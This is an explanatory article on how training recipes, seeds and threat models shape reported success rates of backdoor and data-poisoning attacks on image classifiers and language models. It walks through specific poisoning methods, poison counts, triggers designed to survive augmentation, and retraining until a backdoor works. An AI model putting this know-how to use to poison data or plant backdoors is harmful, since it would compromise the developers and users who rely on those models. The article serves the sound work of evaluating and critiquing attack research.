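# Training settings and random seeds in backdoor attack results

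## What a backdoor attack result measures

A backdoor is a behaviour that a trained machine learning model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small image patch or a phrase. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing gives little sign of the backdoor. Attackers usually plant one by altering a small part of the model's training data. The research dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign detector that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs had a patch the size of a Post-it note on them (*BadNets*).

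Researchers compare attacks by percentages like that one. Each percentage measures an attack on a model trained in one particular way. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that such results are highly sensitive to changes in the experimental setup.

### A simple attack, step by step

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. An attacker might want a classifier trained on it to label any image with a small square in the corner as "airplane". The attacker picks 150 training images at random, pastes the square into each, changes their labels to "airplane" and leaves the other 49,850 unchanged. Someone then trains a classifier on the whole training set. Most of the 150 altered images show frogs, trucks, cats or other non-airplanes, and the square is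 the only thing in them that predicts the label, so the network learns to rely on it.

The evaluator first runs the ordinary test images through the model and measures the share it classifies correctly, which is the clean accuracy. The evaluator then pastes the square into test images and measures the share the model classifies as airplanes, which is the attack success rate (ASR). Evaluators normally leave real airplanes out of the second test, because a model with no backdoor would classify them as airplanes too. On CIFAR-10, this leaves 9,000 images. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran a patch attack of this kind with 0.3% of the training images altered. Clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as the network reached with unaltered data, and the ASR was 100%.

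An attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with the model's clean accuracy, because a broken model that labels every picture an airplane also has an ASR of 100% if airplane is the attacker's target. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that papers reported an ASR for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but a clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%.

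Both measures also apply to text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switch, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch.

The poison count is the number of altered training examples, here 150. The poison rate is that count divided by the size of the training set, here 150/50,000, or 0.3%. The rate also depends on whether the altered examples replace the originals or are added to them. Gu and colleagues added altered copies and kept the originals, so copying 10% of a dataset gives a poison rate of 10/110, about 9.1%.

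The poison rate and the number of altered examples are not interchangeable. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison rate at 1% while they changed the size of the training set. One attack succeeded in about 6% of trials with 5 altered images among 500, and in 92% with 500 among 50,000, although a classifier trained on 500 images performs poorly anyway. Souly and colleagues instead held the number of altered documents fixed. They found that 250 altered documents planted a backdoor in language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

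In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the images, often too subtly for a person to see, and leaves their labels correct. This avoids mislabeled examples, such as a frog labeled "airplane", that someone looking through the training data might notice. The attacker usually alters only images of the target class, so the poison rate can't exceed that class's share of the training set, which is 10% in CIFAR-10 but only 1% in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Five hundred altered airplanes are 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 10% of its airplanes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls the larger figure the class poisoning ratio.

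### What the training settings do

Training the classifier involves most of the choices that matter later. It usually starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and improves them step by step. At each step, the network classifies a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the answers are, and the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

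The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps overshooting, while a low rate is slower but lets the weights settle into finer detail. Most people start high and lower the rate during training, following a plan called the schedule. Optimizers differ in how they use the slope of the loss to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to all weights, often with momentum, which adds part of the earlier updates to each new one. Adam, another common optimizer, scales the update for each weight separately.

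An epoch is one pass through the training set. Tajalli and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with batches of 100 images, which on CIFAR-10 makes 500 steps per epoch and 100,000 steps in total. They cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. With 150 altered images, the network processes each one 200 times, for a total of 30,000 showings. If the order is random, only about 26% of the batches contain at least one altered image (1 − 0.997^100). Training for 100 epochs instead would halve the number of showings without changing the attack.

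Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep reinforcing it. An association learned from 150 images gets little reinforcement, so weight decay probably weakens it more than an association learned from thousands.

Data augmentation randomly changes the training images each time the network trains on them, typically by flipping and cropping. A crop can move the square or remove it. People who train image classifiers have reasons to use augmentation that are unrelated to backdoors. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, augmentation raised its clean accuracy from 87.1% to 95.0%.

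These settings, together with the batch size and the architecture (the layout of the network), make up the training recipe. A standard recipe is the one a competent person would use for the task with no attack in mind.

Training from scratch starts with random weights. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained for one task and adapts it to another, either by adjusting all its weights or by freezing most of them and training only the last layer or layers. Transfer learning helps when data are scarce. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 reached 59.7% clean accuracy when trained from scratch and 80.4% when they froze a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new final layer. An attacker's altered data can affect every weight in a network trained from scratch, but only the unfrozen weights if the data are introduced at the last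 stage of transfer learning.

### One value of a function

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, write training as a function that takes a dataset and a set of training settings and returns a model. One more input completes it. Training involves random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. For example, in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of language models, a single seed determines which examples the attacker alters, the initial values of the new weights and the order of the training data. So the result of an attack is

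ASR(D, r, s),

where D is the poisoned dataset, r the recipe and s the seed. To compute it, train a model on D with recipe r and seed s, add the trigger to n test inputs, and divide the number of inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output by n. One complete training of one model on one poisoned dataset is a run, and each run yields one value of the function.

An attack's result depends on the training settings and the random seed. Six settings with two options each give 64 recipes, and five seeds per recipe give 320 possible results for a single poisoned dataset. A paper usually reports one. Tajalli and colleagues trained each configuration in their main experiments once. For WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, they reported an ASR of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images altered. Unlike most authors, they then repeated the training with four more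 seeds. WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, while that of the simple patch attack varied by less than half a percentage point. The single reported value was therefore a good guide to the patch attack's ASR but not to WaNet's, and readers could not have told this from the reported values alone.

When training stops also affects the measured result. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies models that several organisations train jointly, each holding different facts about the same people or things. The attack success rate (ASR) of one attack varied substantially between epochs, so a run could look successful because it happened to end when the ASR was high.

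### Who chooses the recipe and the seed

When the training settings or random seed happen to favor the attack, whether that weakens the result depends on who would choose them in a real attack. A paper's threat model describes what the attacker controls and what is left to the victim, the party that trains or deploys the attacked model. Most papers use one of three threat models.

**The attacker supplies only data.** Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume an attacker who controls part of the training data, while training happens in a trusted environment. Souly and colleagues' attacker changes documents that end up in a developer's training set, for instance by editing public web pages. The attacker decides which examples to alter and how. The victim picks the training settings and the seed without the attack in mind, so the attacker has to guess them. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues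 (2021) designed altered images on a stand-in network and then trained new victim models on them. The average attack success rate was about 85% when the victim model had the same architecture as the stand-in, ResNet-18, and about 30% when it had one of two other architectures.

**The attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it.** The upload may be a whole model or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user attaches to a large model. The attacker picks both the recipe and the seed, can train as many times as the budget allows, and can upload the best result. An ASR obtained by careful tuning therefore describes the danger fairly, provided that users run the model unchanged. If the victim trains the model further, the attacker does not choose the recipe or seed for that training. Gu and colleagues tested this with a backdoored detector for American traffic signs, retraining its last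 layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived but was much weaker. The retrained model had 74.9% accuracy on ordinary images and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model that began from a clean American detector.

**The attacker controls the victim's whole training run.** This happens when a customer pays an outside firm to train a model. In Gu and colleagues' version, the customer specifies the architecture and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private set of test images is high enough. The trainer chooses everything else, including the learning rate, the batch size and the seed, and may even set weights by hand. In some of their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the batch size before training would converge. An attacker who supplies only data could not make those changes, but they noted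 that one who controls training could.

Tajalli and colleagues class WaNet among the attacks that need control of training. An attacker with that control can train five models, test them all and deliver the one with an ASR of 99.8%, losing only some computing time on the run at 63.6%. If an attack that only supplies data had the same spread, the victim would train once with a seed the attacker couldn't choose, and the attacker would have to accept the result. A setting is favourable if it raises attack success and the victim would be the one choosing it in the stated threat model. A result that needs a favourable setting is weaker than it looks.

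### Two different success rates

Authors also use "success rate" for two measurements that are easy to confuse. To compare their attack with earlier ones, Souri and colleagues trained a network on the altered data and tested it on 1,000 triggered images. Their result is an ASR as defined above, the share of triggered images that one model misclassifies, averaged over several pairs of classes. In each of their trials, Schwarzschild and colleagues sampled a target image and a set of training images to alter, trained a model, and checked whether it misclassified the target. Their success rate is the share of 100 such trials that worked.

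The term "attack success rate" can refer to different measurements. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that depend on the type of graphics processor running the model. It reports an "attack success rate" above 94% for almost all pairs of processors, based on 100 repetitions of the attack, each with a newly drawn set of target inputs.

If the target image is chosen at random, a one-image trial succeeds with probability equal to the model's misclassification rate on triggered images. Over many runs, the share of successful trials therefore approaches the average of that rate, but it doesn't show how the rate varies from run to run. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced one clean-label attack in its original setting, and it succeeded in 86 of 100 trials. That could happen if every model misclassified about 86% of triggered images, or if 86 models misclassified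 all of them and 14 misclassified none. In the first case, an attacker who fails with one image can try another. In the second, no image would work against those 14 models.

Testing 1,000 images on a single model has the opposite weakness. It measures that model's success rate, a, very precisely but gives no information about the next model. In the all-or-nothing case, the result would be 100% or 0%, depending on the seed. Souri and colleagues trained many models and tested many images on each, so they could see the spread. They reported that the attack succeeded on almost every triggered image for some models and on very few for others.

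## Listing the training settings and who chose them

The first step in judging a backdoor result is to list every training setting used to produce it. Next to each setting, the reader writes the value a standard recipe would use and who would choose it in the stated threat model. A setting needs a closer look if its value differs from the standard recipe and the victim would choose it. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues is useful for practicing this because it covers four well-known attacks whose inventors all trained their victim models differently.

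### Four attacks and their original tests

All four attacks keep the labels correct. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope have no trigger, so they aren't strictly backdoors. They make a model misclassify one particular image, the target. But they depend on the victim's training in much the same way as backdoors do, and researchers often compare the two kinds of attack.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced Feature Collision. An attacker who wants a model to call a certain airplane a frog starts with a picture of a frog. The attacker changes its pixels slightly until its features, the numbers that reach the network's last layer, nearly match those of the airplane. Formally, the altered image x minimises

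‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f gives the features, t is the airplane, b is the original frog and β sets how closely x must resemble b. People still see a frog and label it as one. A network that learns this label may then call the airplane a frog too. In one test, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large network to tell dogs from fish, and a single altered image was enough in all 1,099 trials. In another, they retrained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10. That took 50 altered images, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target, and worked in about 60% of 30 trials for one pair of classes.

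Convex Polytope is meant for attackers who can't see the victim's network. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) altered five ship images so that their features surround those of a target frog. The frog's features are then a weighted average of the ships' features. If a linear last layer scores all five ships higher for "ship" than for any other class, the same must hold for their average, so the model classifies the frog as a ship. The victim fine-tuned on 500 images, and for most of the networks tested, the attack succeeded on roughly half or more of the target frogs.

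The trigger in the Clean-Label Backdoor is a 3×3 pattern in the corner of the image. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that pasting the pattern onto correctly labelled birds achieves little, because the network can recognise the birds without it. They therefore changed the pixels slightly to make the birds hard for a network to recognise, and then added the pattern. They trained the victim networks from scratch. With 75 altered images, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for half of the ten classes.

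Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. They altered images of the target class until their features resembled those of other images with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned the last layer of a small network to tell two classes apart, using 800 altered images. Accuracy on triggered images was 18.2%, compared with 99.3% for a clean model.

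### The audit table

The table below lists the settings for the CIFAR-10 test of each attack. The table's standard recipe comes from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. For a different task, an auditor could take the recipe from respected work unrelated to attacks, ideally before looking at the attack's results.

| Setting | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Standard recipe | Who chooses |
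|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 50 | 5 | 20 to 5,000 | 800 | – | Attacker |
| Trigger | None | None | 3×3 corner pattern | 8×8 corner patch | – | Attacker |
| Network | Small AlexNet | Eight larger networks | Narrow ResNet | Simplified AlexNet | ResNet-18 | Victim |
| Layers trained on altered data | All, from trained weights | Last (all in some tests) | All, from random weights | Last | All from random weights, or last | Victim |
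| Fine-tuning data | Same images as pre-training | 500 other CIFAR-10 images | No fine-tuning | 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | CIFAR-10, after pre-training on CIFAR-100 | Victim |
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam | SGD with momentum | Not given | SGD with momentum | Victim |
| Starting learning rate | 0.0000185 | 0.1 (last layer) | 0.1 | Not given | 0.1 from scratch, 0.01 fine-tuning | Victim |
| Epochs | 10 | 60 (code default) | 100 | Not given | 200 from scratch, 40 fine-tuning | Victim |
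| Weight decay | Not given | 0 (code default) | 0.0002 | Not given | 0.0002 | Victim |
| Augmentation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None at first, then flips and crops | Not mentioned | Flips and crops | Victim |
| Seed | Not given | Not given | One fixed value (code default) | Not given | Arbitrary | Victim |

In all four papers the attacker supplies only images, so the victim chooses the network and every setting below it. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network and its weights, while Turner and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure. Zhu and colleagues assume only that the attacker can collect similar data. An attacker who knows the settings can design images to suit them.

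Checking what a paper lets the attacker do is safer than relying on the threat model it cites, because papers can describe the same earlier work differently. Saha and colleagues adopt the threat model of Gu and colleagues, which they describe as an attacker providing data to a victim. Turner and colleagues say that the attacker in Gu and colleagues' work trains the model.

**Optimizer.** SGD with momentum is the usual choice for image networks of this kind, but the first two attacks used Adam. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose fine-tuning settings that made the victim overfit, meaning that it fits its training images almost perfectly, including odd ones. Overfitting is necessary because their attack works only if the network learns to label the altered ships as ships. They argue that a rational victim would overfit anyway, since accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training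 loss has levelled off. There is some support for this, since ResNet-18 also classified 99.98% of its training images correctly when Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned it with their standard recipe. Still, a real attacker couldn't tune the victim's settings, so this entry stays marked as possibly favourable until someone tries ordinary settings.

**Architecture.** Shafahi and colleagues used a small network to keep run times short, because they had to retrain it hundreds of times. That is a sensible reason for a researcher, but a victim wouldn't have it. The small network probably also helped the attack. They say varied altered images work because a "moderately-sized network" can't learn features that separate the target from all of them.

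In the test with dogs and fish, the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image whatever its label. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. When they retrained all the layers of the small network, an attack with a single altered image failed because the early layers adjusted and moved the altered frog's features back among those of the other frogs. Saha and colleagues found a similar effect on larger photographs. Training the last three layers instead of only the last one cut the share of triggered images that the model misclassified from about 50% to 35%.

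**Overlapping data.** In the CIFAR-10 test of Feature Collision, the victim first trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and then continued on the same images with the altered ones added. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to letting an attacker change the training set only for the last few epochs. Zhu and colleagues avoided this overlap by pre-training on 4,800 images per class and fine-tuning on 50 of the remaining 200. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that the other two fine-tuning attacks also have overlapping data, but in Zhu and colleagues' case the overlap was in the re-creation, not the original test. The original test was still an odd case of transfer learning, since a victim with a network trained on 48,000 images of ten classes has little reason to fine-tune it on 500 more of the same classes. Saha and colleagues don't specify which CIFAR-10 images they used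 for pre-training.

Published code can fill gaps in a paper. The number of epochs and the weight decay in the table come from Zhu and colleagues' script, *craft_poisons_transfer.py*, as their paper gives neither. These are the script's default values, and the experiments may have used others. Code can also show that a measurement differs from its definition in the paper. Turner and colleagues define the ASR over test images that don't belong to the target class. In their repository, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks code* (2019), the number labelled "attack success rate" is calculated over images that the model didn't assign to the target class before the trigger was added. The two rates are close when clean accuracy is high.

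Printed numbers also need checking. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the fine-tuning learning rate in their re-creation of Feature Collision as 0.001 × 0.5⁶ = 0.00015625. The correct product is 0.000015625, which is close to the 0.0000185 in the original paper. Anyone who copied the printed result would train with a learning rate ten times too high.

### Why two statements about augmentation disagree

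Schwarzschild and colleagues tick data augmentation for the Clean-Label Backdoor in their summary of the original experiments, but they write that none of the baselines used it. Both statements are correct because they refer to different experiments. A tick means that the original authors used a setting at least once. The baselines are Schwarzschild and colleagues' own re-creations, each based on one of the original tests.

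Turner and colleagues first trained without augmentation to keep other factors out of the comparison, and added it in later experiments. (These details are from the 2019 version of the paper. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2018 version.) The re-created baseline follows the earlier tests, with the pattern in one corner and no augmentation. When Turner and colleagues added random flips and small crops, the one-corner attack became essentially ineffective. They then put the pattern in all four corners so that it would survive flips and stay visible after crops. Augmentation made the four-corner attack more successful. They suspect that augmented images are harder to learn, which makes the network rely more on the pattern.

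A tick for augmentation in an audit table could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the one-corner attack works with augmentation. The table needs a separate entry for each experiment whose result the reader wants to use. A non-standard setting also doesn't always favour the attack. Turner and colleagues found that leaving out augmentation helped the one-corner attack but hurt the four-corner one, and only an experiment could have shown which would happen.

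### Using clean accuracy to spot a weak recipe

Readers can use clean accuracy to spot a weak training recipe even when a paper leaves out the settings. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, augmentation raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 95.0%, so the recipe without it made more than two and a half times as many mistakes. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, went from 82.0% to 93.4%. A paper that reports 87% for ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 training set has probably left out augmentation or something equally important.

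The comparison has to use the same network and amount of data. The small AlexNet from the Feature Collision paper reached 74.5% in the original work. Using augmentation, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained it to 82.4% with Adam and 85.9% with SGD. A result of 86% would therefore be good for this network but poor for ResNet-18. Turner and colleagues' narrow ResNet reached 87% without augmentation and 92% with it.

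Many attack papers instead train one model on clean data and another on altered data, and show that the two have nearly the same accuracy. This tests whether the victim would notice the attack, but it can't reveal a weak training recipe, because both models use the same one. Turner and colleagues' attacks had no visible effect on accuracy under either of their recipes, except when the attack altered every image in the target class.

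High clean accuracy also doesn't rule out an effect of the training recipe on the attack result, because two learning rates might give the same accuracy on ordinary images and very different attack success rates. Easy tasks also hide differences between recipes. On CIFAR-10, Saha and colleagues' two-class models averaged 100% accuracy on clean images without the attack and 97.1% with it, which leaves little room for a better recipe to improve accuracy.

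### The case for favourable settings

Researchers can reasonably defend using favourable settings because one success proves that a vulnerability exists. Shafahi and colleagues noted that most earlier attacks assumed some control over labels, so those attacks don't apply to datasets where people check every label. A single correctly labelled image that changes a model's behaviour shows that such checks don't guarantee safety, even if the model was small or the learning rate unusual. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise the test settings of all four attacks, but they also say that proof-of-concept papers have great value.

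Later work supports this defence, since anyone who dismissed the early attacks for their easy settings would have underestimated the attacks that followed. Souri and colleagues report that the Hidden Trigger attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch, but they later built a hidden-trigger attack that does. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes Feature Collision as the dominant approach of its time and presents a clean-label attack on networks trained from random weights.

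But one successful attack proves only that ASR(D, r, s) is high for at least one recipe r and one seed s. A developer deciding how much to worry needs to know the ASR for the recipe they would use, with a seed that nobody chose to help the attacker. One success can't establish that, and it can't establish which of two attacks is more dangerous if they were tested with different recipes.

The case for using a favourable training recipe depends on the threat model. If the attacker supplies only data, a success under that recipe shows that victims who use it are at risk, and the result's practical importance depends on how many do. Fine-tuning only the last layer is common, so an attack that works only in that setting still matters. Turner and colleagues justify assuming that the attacker knows the recipe by saying that most developers use the same standard methods. If so, the main test should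 use those methods too, including augmentation, which they describe as typical.

An attacker who trains the model, whether to publish it or to deliver it to a customer, may need to succeed only once. The attacker can choose unusual training settings, but only if the resulting model is good enough for someone to accept. For example, a customer who asks for a ResNet-18 with at least 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would reject one trained without augmentation that reaches only 87%.

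### Retraining until the attack works

A publisher can also try again. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent. All m runs fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each run independently succeeds with probability p = 0.3 and the publisher does m = 10 runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. An attack that fails in most runs is therefore still very likely to give the publisher a working model. For a 95% chance of success, the publisher needs 9 runs if p is 0.3, 59 if it is 0.05 and 299 if it is 0.01. The publisher may be able to do hundreds of runs for a small adapter, but not for a large model trained from scratch.

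The publisher must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy because they know the trigger and can measure both the ASR and the clean accuracy before release, as the attacker in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* can.

Runs on the same poisoned dataset may not succeed or fail independently. If 30% of poisoned datasets work with every seed and the other 70% work with none, the average success rate is still 0.3, but ten runs on a single dataset have only a 30% chance of producing at least one success, because they all work or all fail. A publisher would then have to choose new examples to alter for each attempt, as well as a new seed.

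An attacker who supplies only data gets one attempt each time a victim trains a model, with a 0.3 chance of success in this example. The attacker can practice on their own models and use the results to design better images, which may raise that chance. If ten victims independently train on the same altered data, the chance that at least one model has the backdoor is again 0.97, but the attacker can't choose which one. The chance of success against a particular company is still 0.3.

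The same formula applies to researchers. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, researchers who train ten models and report only the best will have a success to report 97% of the time. That result fairly describes the threat from an attacker who publishes the model, provided that the researchers also report the number of attempts. If the attacker only supplies data, the success rate to report is 30%.

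## Retraining under a standard recipe with data augmentation

Retraining is the only way to test whether the settings identified in an audit as possibly helping an attack actually did. The evaluator keeps everything the attacker controls unchanged, trains new victim models under the standard recipe and compares the success rates with the original ones. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this for the four attacks in the audit table, all four rates fell sharply. Later attacks designed to account for augmentation have remained more effective.

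### The 2021 reruns

Schwarzschild and colleagues first re-created one original test of each attack as a baseline, then changed part of the setup and reran it. They ran 100 trials per experiment. In each trial they picked one of ten trained models of the same type, a random target and random images to alter. The original Feature Collision paper used 30 trials per experiment and the Convex Polytope paper used 50, both always on the same trained models.

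The table gives the success rates in per cent. Normalization rescales the colour values in each channel to a similar range. A limit of 8/255 means that the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Setup | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalization, augmentation, Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
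| Normalization, augmentation, SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (as baseline) | 80 | 18 |
| Victim network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (as baseline) | 2 |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Pixel changes limited to 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |

For Convex Polytope with augmentation and SGD, the paper gives 19.09% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. The appendix figure is more credible because 100 trials can only produce a whole-number percentage. A rate of 19.09% would match 21 successes in 110 trials. The Hidden Trigger baseline is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 69% but a comparison of different trigger patterns implies 59%. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion that the attacks became much weaker.

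### Separating the changes

In the SGD row, up to three settings change at once (optimizer, normalization and augmentation), depending on the attack. The comparison is clearest for the Hidden Trigger Backdoor, because its baseline already used SGD and normalization. Augmentation was the only addition, and attack success fell from 69% to 11%.

Convex Polytope's baseline already included normalization. Adding augmentation while keeping Adam cut its success from 88% to 37%, and switching to SGD cut it further to 12%. For Feature Collision, adding normalization and augmentation together cut success from 92% to 42%. Switching to SGD did not lower it further. Success was then 51%, but with 100 trials per setting, the nine-point difference could easily be chance.

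Schwarzschild and colleagues write that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their results support this for Convex Polytope but not for Feature Collision. They give no result for SGD without augmentation, so the effect of the optimizer alone is unknown. The Convex Polytope comparison is also a little unclear. Their list of trained models includes no ResNet-18 pre-trained with Adam, so the optimizer may have differed only during fine-tuning. To separate the effects of optimizer and augmentation, an evaluator needs to run all four combinations of the two settings.

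The stage of training that uses augmentation also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues say they added it to pre-training in these reruns. Three of the four attacks insert their altered images only during fine-tuning, so the crops and flips may never have been applied to those images. In that case, augmentation would have weakened the attacks by changing the network, perhaps by making it fit its training data less closely. The small AlexNet used for Feature Collision classified 99.99% of its training images correctly without augmentation, 98.8% with augmentation and SGD, and 90.4% with augmentation and Adam. The attack did slightly better with SGD than with Adam, as one would expect if it needs a close fit, but two data points are weak evidence.

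The Clean-Label Backdoor attack uses a model trained from scratch, so augmentation did apply to the altered images. Its 1% success rate is about what a model with no backdoor would produce. The narrow ResNet is about 92% accurate with augmentation, so if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would receive about 0.9% of images. But this rerun used the one-corner pattern, so it doesn't test the four-corner version that Turner and colleagues designed for augmented training.

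### Other networks, classes and triggers

Switching the victim to ResNet-18 made Feature Collision almost completely ineffective. The switch barely affected the Clean-Label Backdoor, which had failed under data augmentation, so an attack can pass one of these checks and fail another. Convex Polytope improved from 88% to 100% under one of the more realistic conditions, in which the victim's network was pretrained on CIFAR-100 rather than on the same images later used for fine-tuning.

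Designing the altered images for the wrong network also reduced attack success. Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor stayed below 20% when the victim used an architecture the attacker hadn't prepared for. The Clean-Label Backdoor stayed at 86% because its baseline already used one network to design the images and another as the victim.

Surprisingly, the attacks succeeded less often in the reruns on the original papers' class pairs than on random pairs. Feature Collision succeeded 80% of the time on frogs and airplanes, compared with 92% on random pairs, and Convex Polytope succeeded 83% of the time on ships and frogs, compared with 88%. The gap for Convex Polytope could be chance. Fixed pairs can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, and random pairs are safer even when nobody has picked a favourable pair.

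The trigger also made a large difference. Shrinking the Hidden Trigger patch from 8×8 to 3×3 pixels reduced success from 69% to 20%. Enlarging the Clean-Label pattern from 3×3 to 8×8 raised it from 86% to 100%, but when Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced that pattern with a 3×3 version of the Hidden Trigger patch, success dropped to 2%. The attacker chooses the trigger, so an effective one isn't a favourable setting in the sense used here. But a fair comparison between two attacks needs triggers of the same size.

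Larger training sets with the same 1% poison rate raised the success rates of some attacks and lowered those of others. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% with 500 training images to 26% with 50,000, while the Hidden Trigger Backdoor's rose from 26% to 53%.

### How crops and flips affect a trigger

Random crops and flips often damage a trigger in the corner of an image. The CIFAR-10 recipe in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) adds a border of 4 blank pixels around each 32×32 image, cuts out a random 32×32 window and mirrors the result half the time. The window has 9 possible positions in each direction. A 3×3 square in the bottom right corner stays whole only if the window hasn't moved up or left from the center, which is true of 5 positions in each direction. The square is therefore whole in 25 of 81 crops (31%) and completely gone in 32 (40%). Mirroring moves half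 of the remaining squares to the left side and reverses their pattern, so only about 15% of the augmented images contain the whole square as the attacker will use it at test time.

Augmentation causes a different problem for attacks without a visible pattern. Shifting one of Feature Collision's altered frogs by a few pixels changes its features, which may then no longer match those of the target airplane. Changing the target image also weakens these attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored it at test time, Feature Collision's success fell from 92% to 7% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%.

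An attack that uses a simple visible trigger and changed labels may still work under this recipe. In the opening example, these crops would leave the square whole in about 9,300 of the 30,000 showings, and the network would still have to use the square to fit the changed labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, so the network can fit them without using a damaged trigger.

An attacker can choose a trigger that survives crops and flips, such as the four-corner pattern. Turner and colleagues also tested a faint version of it with augmented training, and the attack worked with 300 or more altered images. Whenever the faint pattern succeeded on more than 20% of test images, using a fully visible pattern at test time raised success to essentially 100%.

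*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports that rotation, crops and flips damage triggers in a fixed position, but are less effective against triggers spread over the whole image and may even strengthen them. A fair test therefore includes augmentation, but an evaluator shouldn't assume it will favour the defender.

### Attacks designed to survive augmentation

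An attacker who expects augmentation can include it when designing the altered images. Geiping and colleagues did this for Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack on a single target image with no trigger. The attack tries to make the altered images push the network's weights in the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target would. Formally, the attacker minimises

1 − cos(∇L(t, y′), Σ ∇L(Tᵢ(xᵢ + Δᵢ), yᵢ)).

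∇L is the gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the weights. The target is t, and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants for it. Each xᵢ is a training image with its correct label yᵢ, and Δᵢ is the small change the attacker makes to it. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. At every design step, the computer draws a new random transformation Tᵢ for each altered image, consisting of a shift, a crop and possibly a flip, so the process keeps only changes that still work after many draws.

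Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered, a limit of 16/255 and ten random targets, training eight new ResNet-18 models for each:

| Augmentation during design | Augmentation by the victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

The attack lost two thirds of its success when the victim used augmentation, but regained most of that when the attacker prepared for it. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten targets, but the differences are large. The 2021 reruns therefore show only that particular attacks depended on training without augmentation. An attacker who knows about this weakness may be able to fix it.

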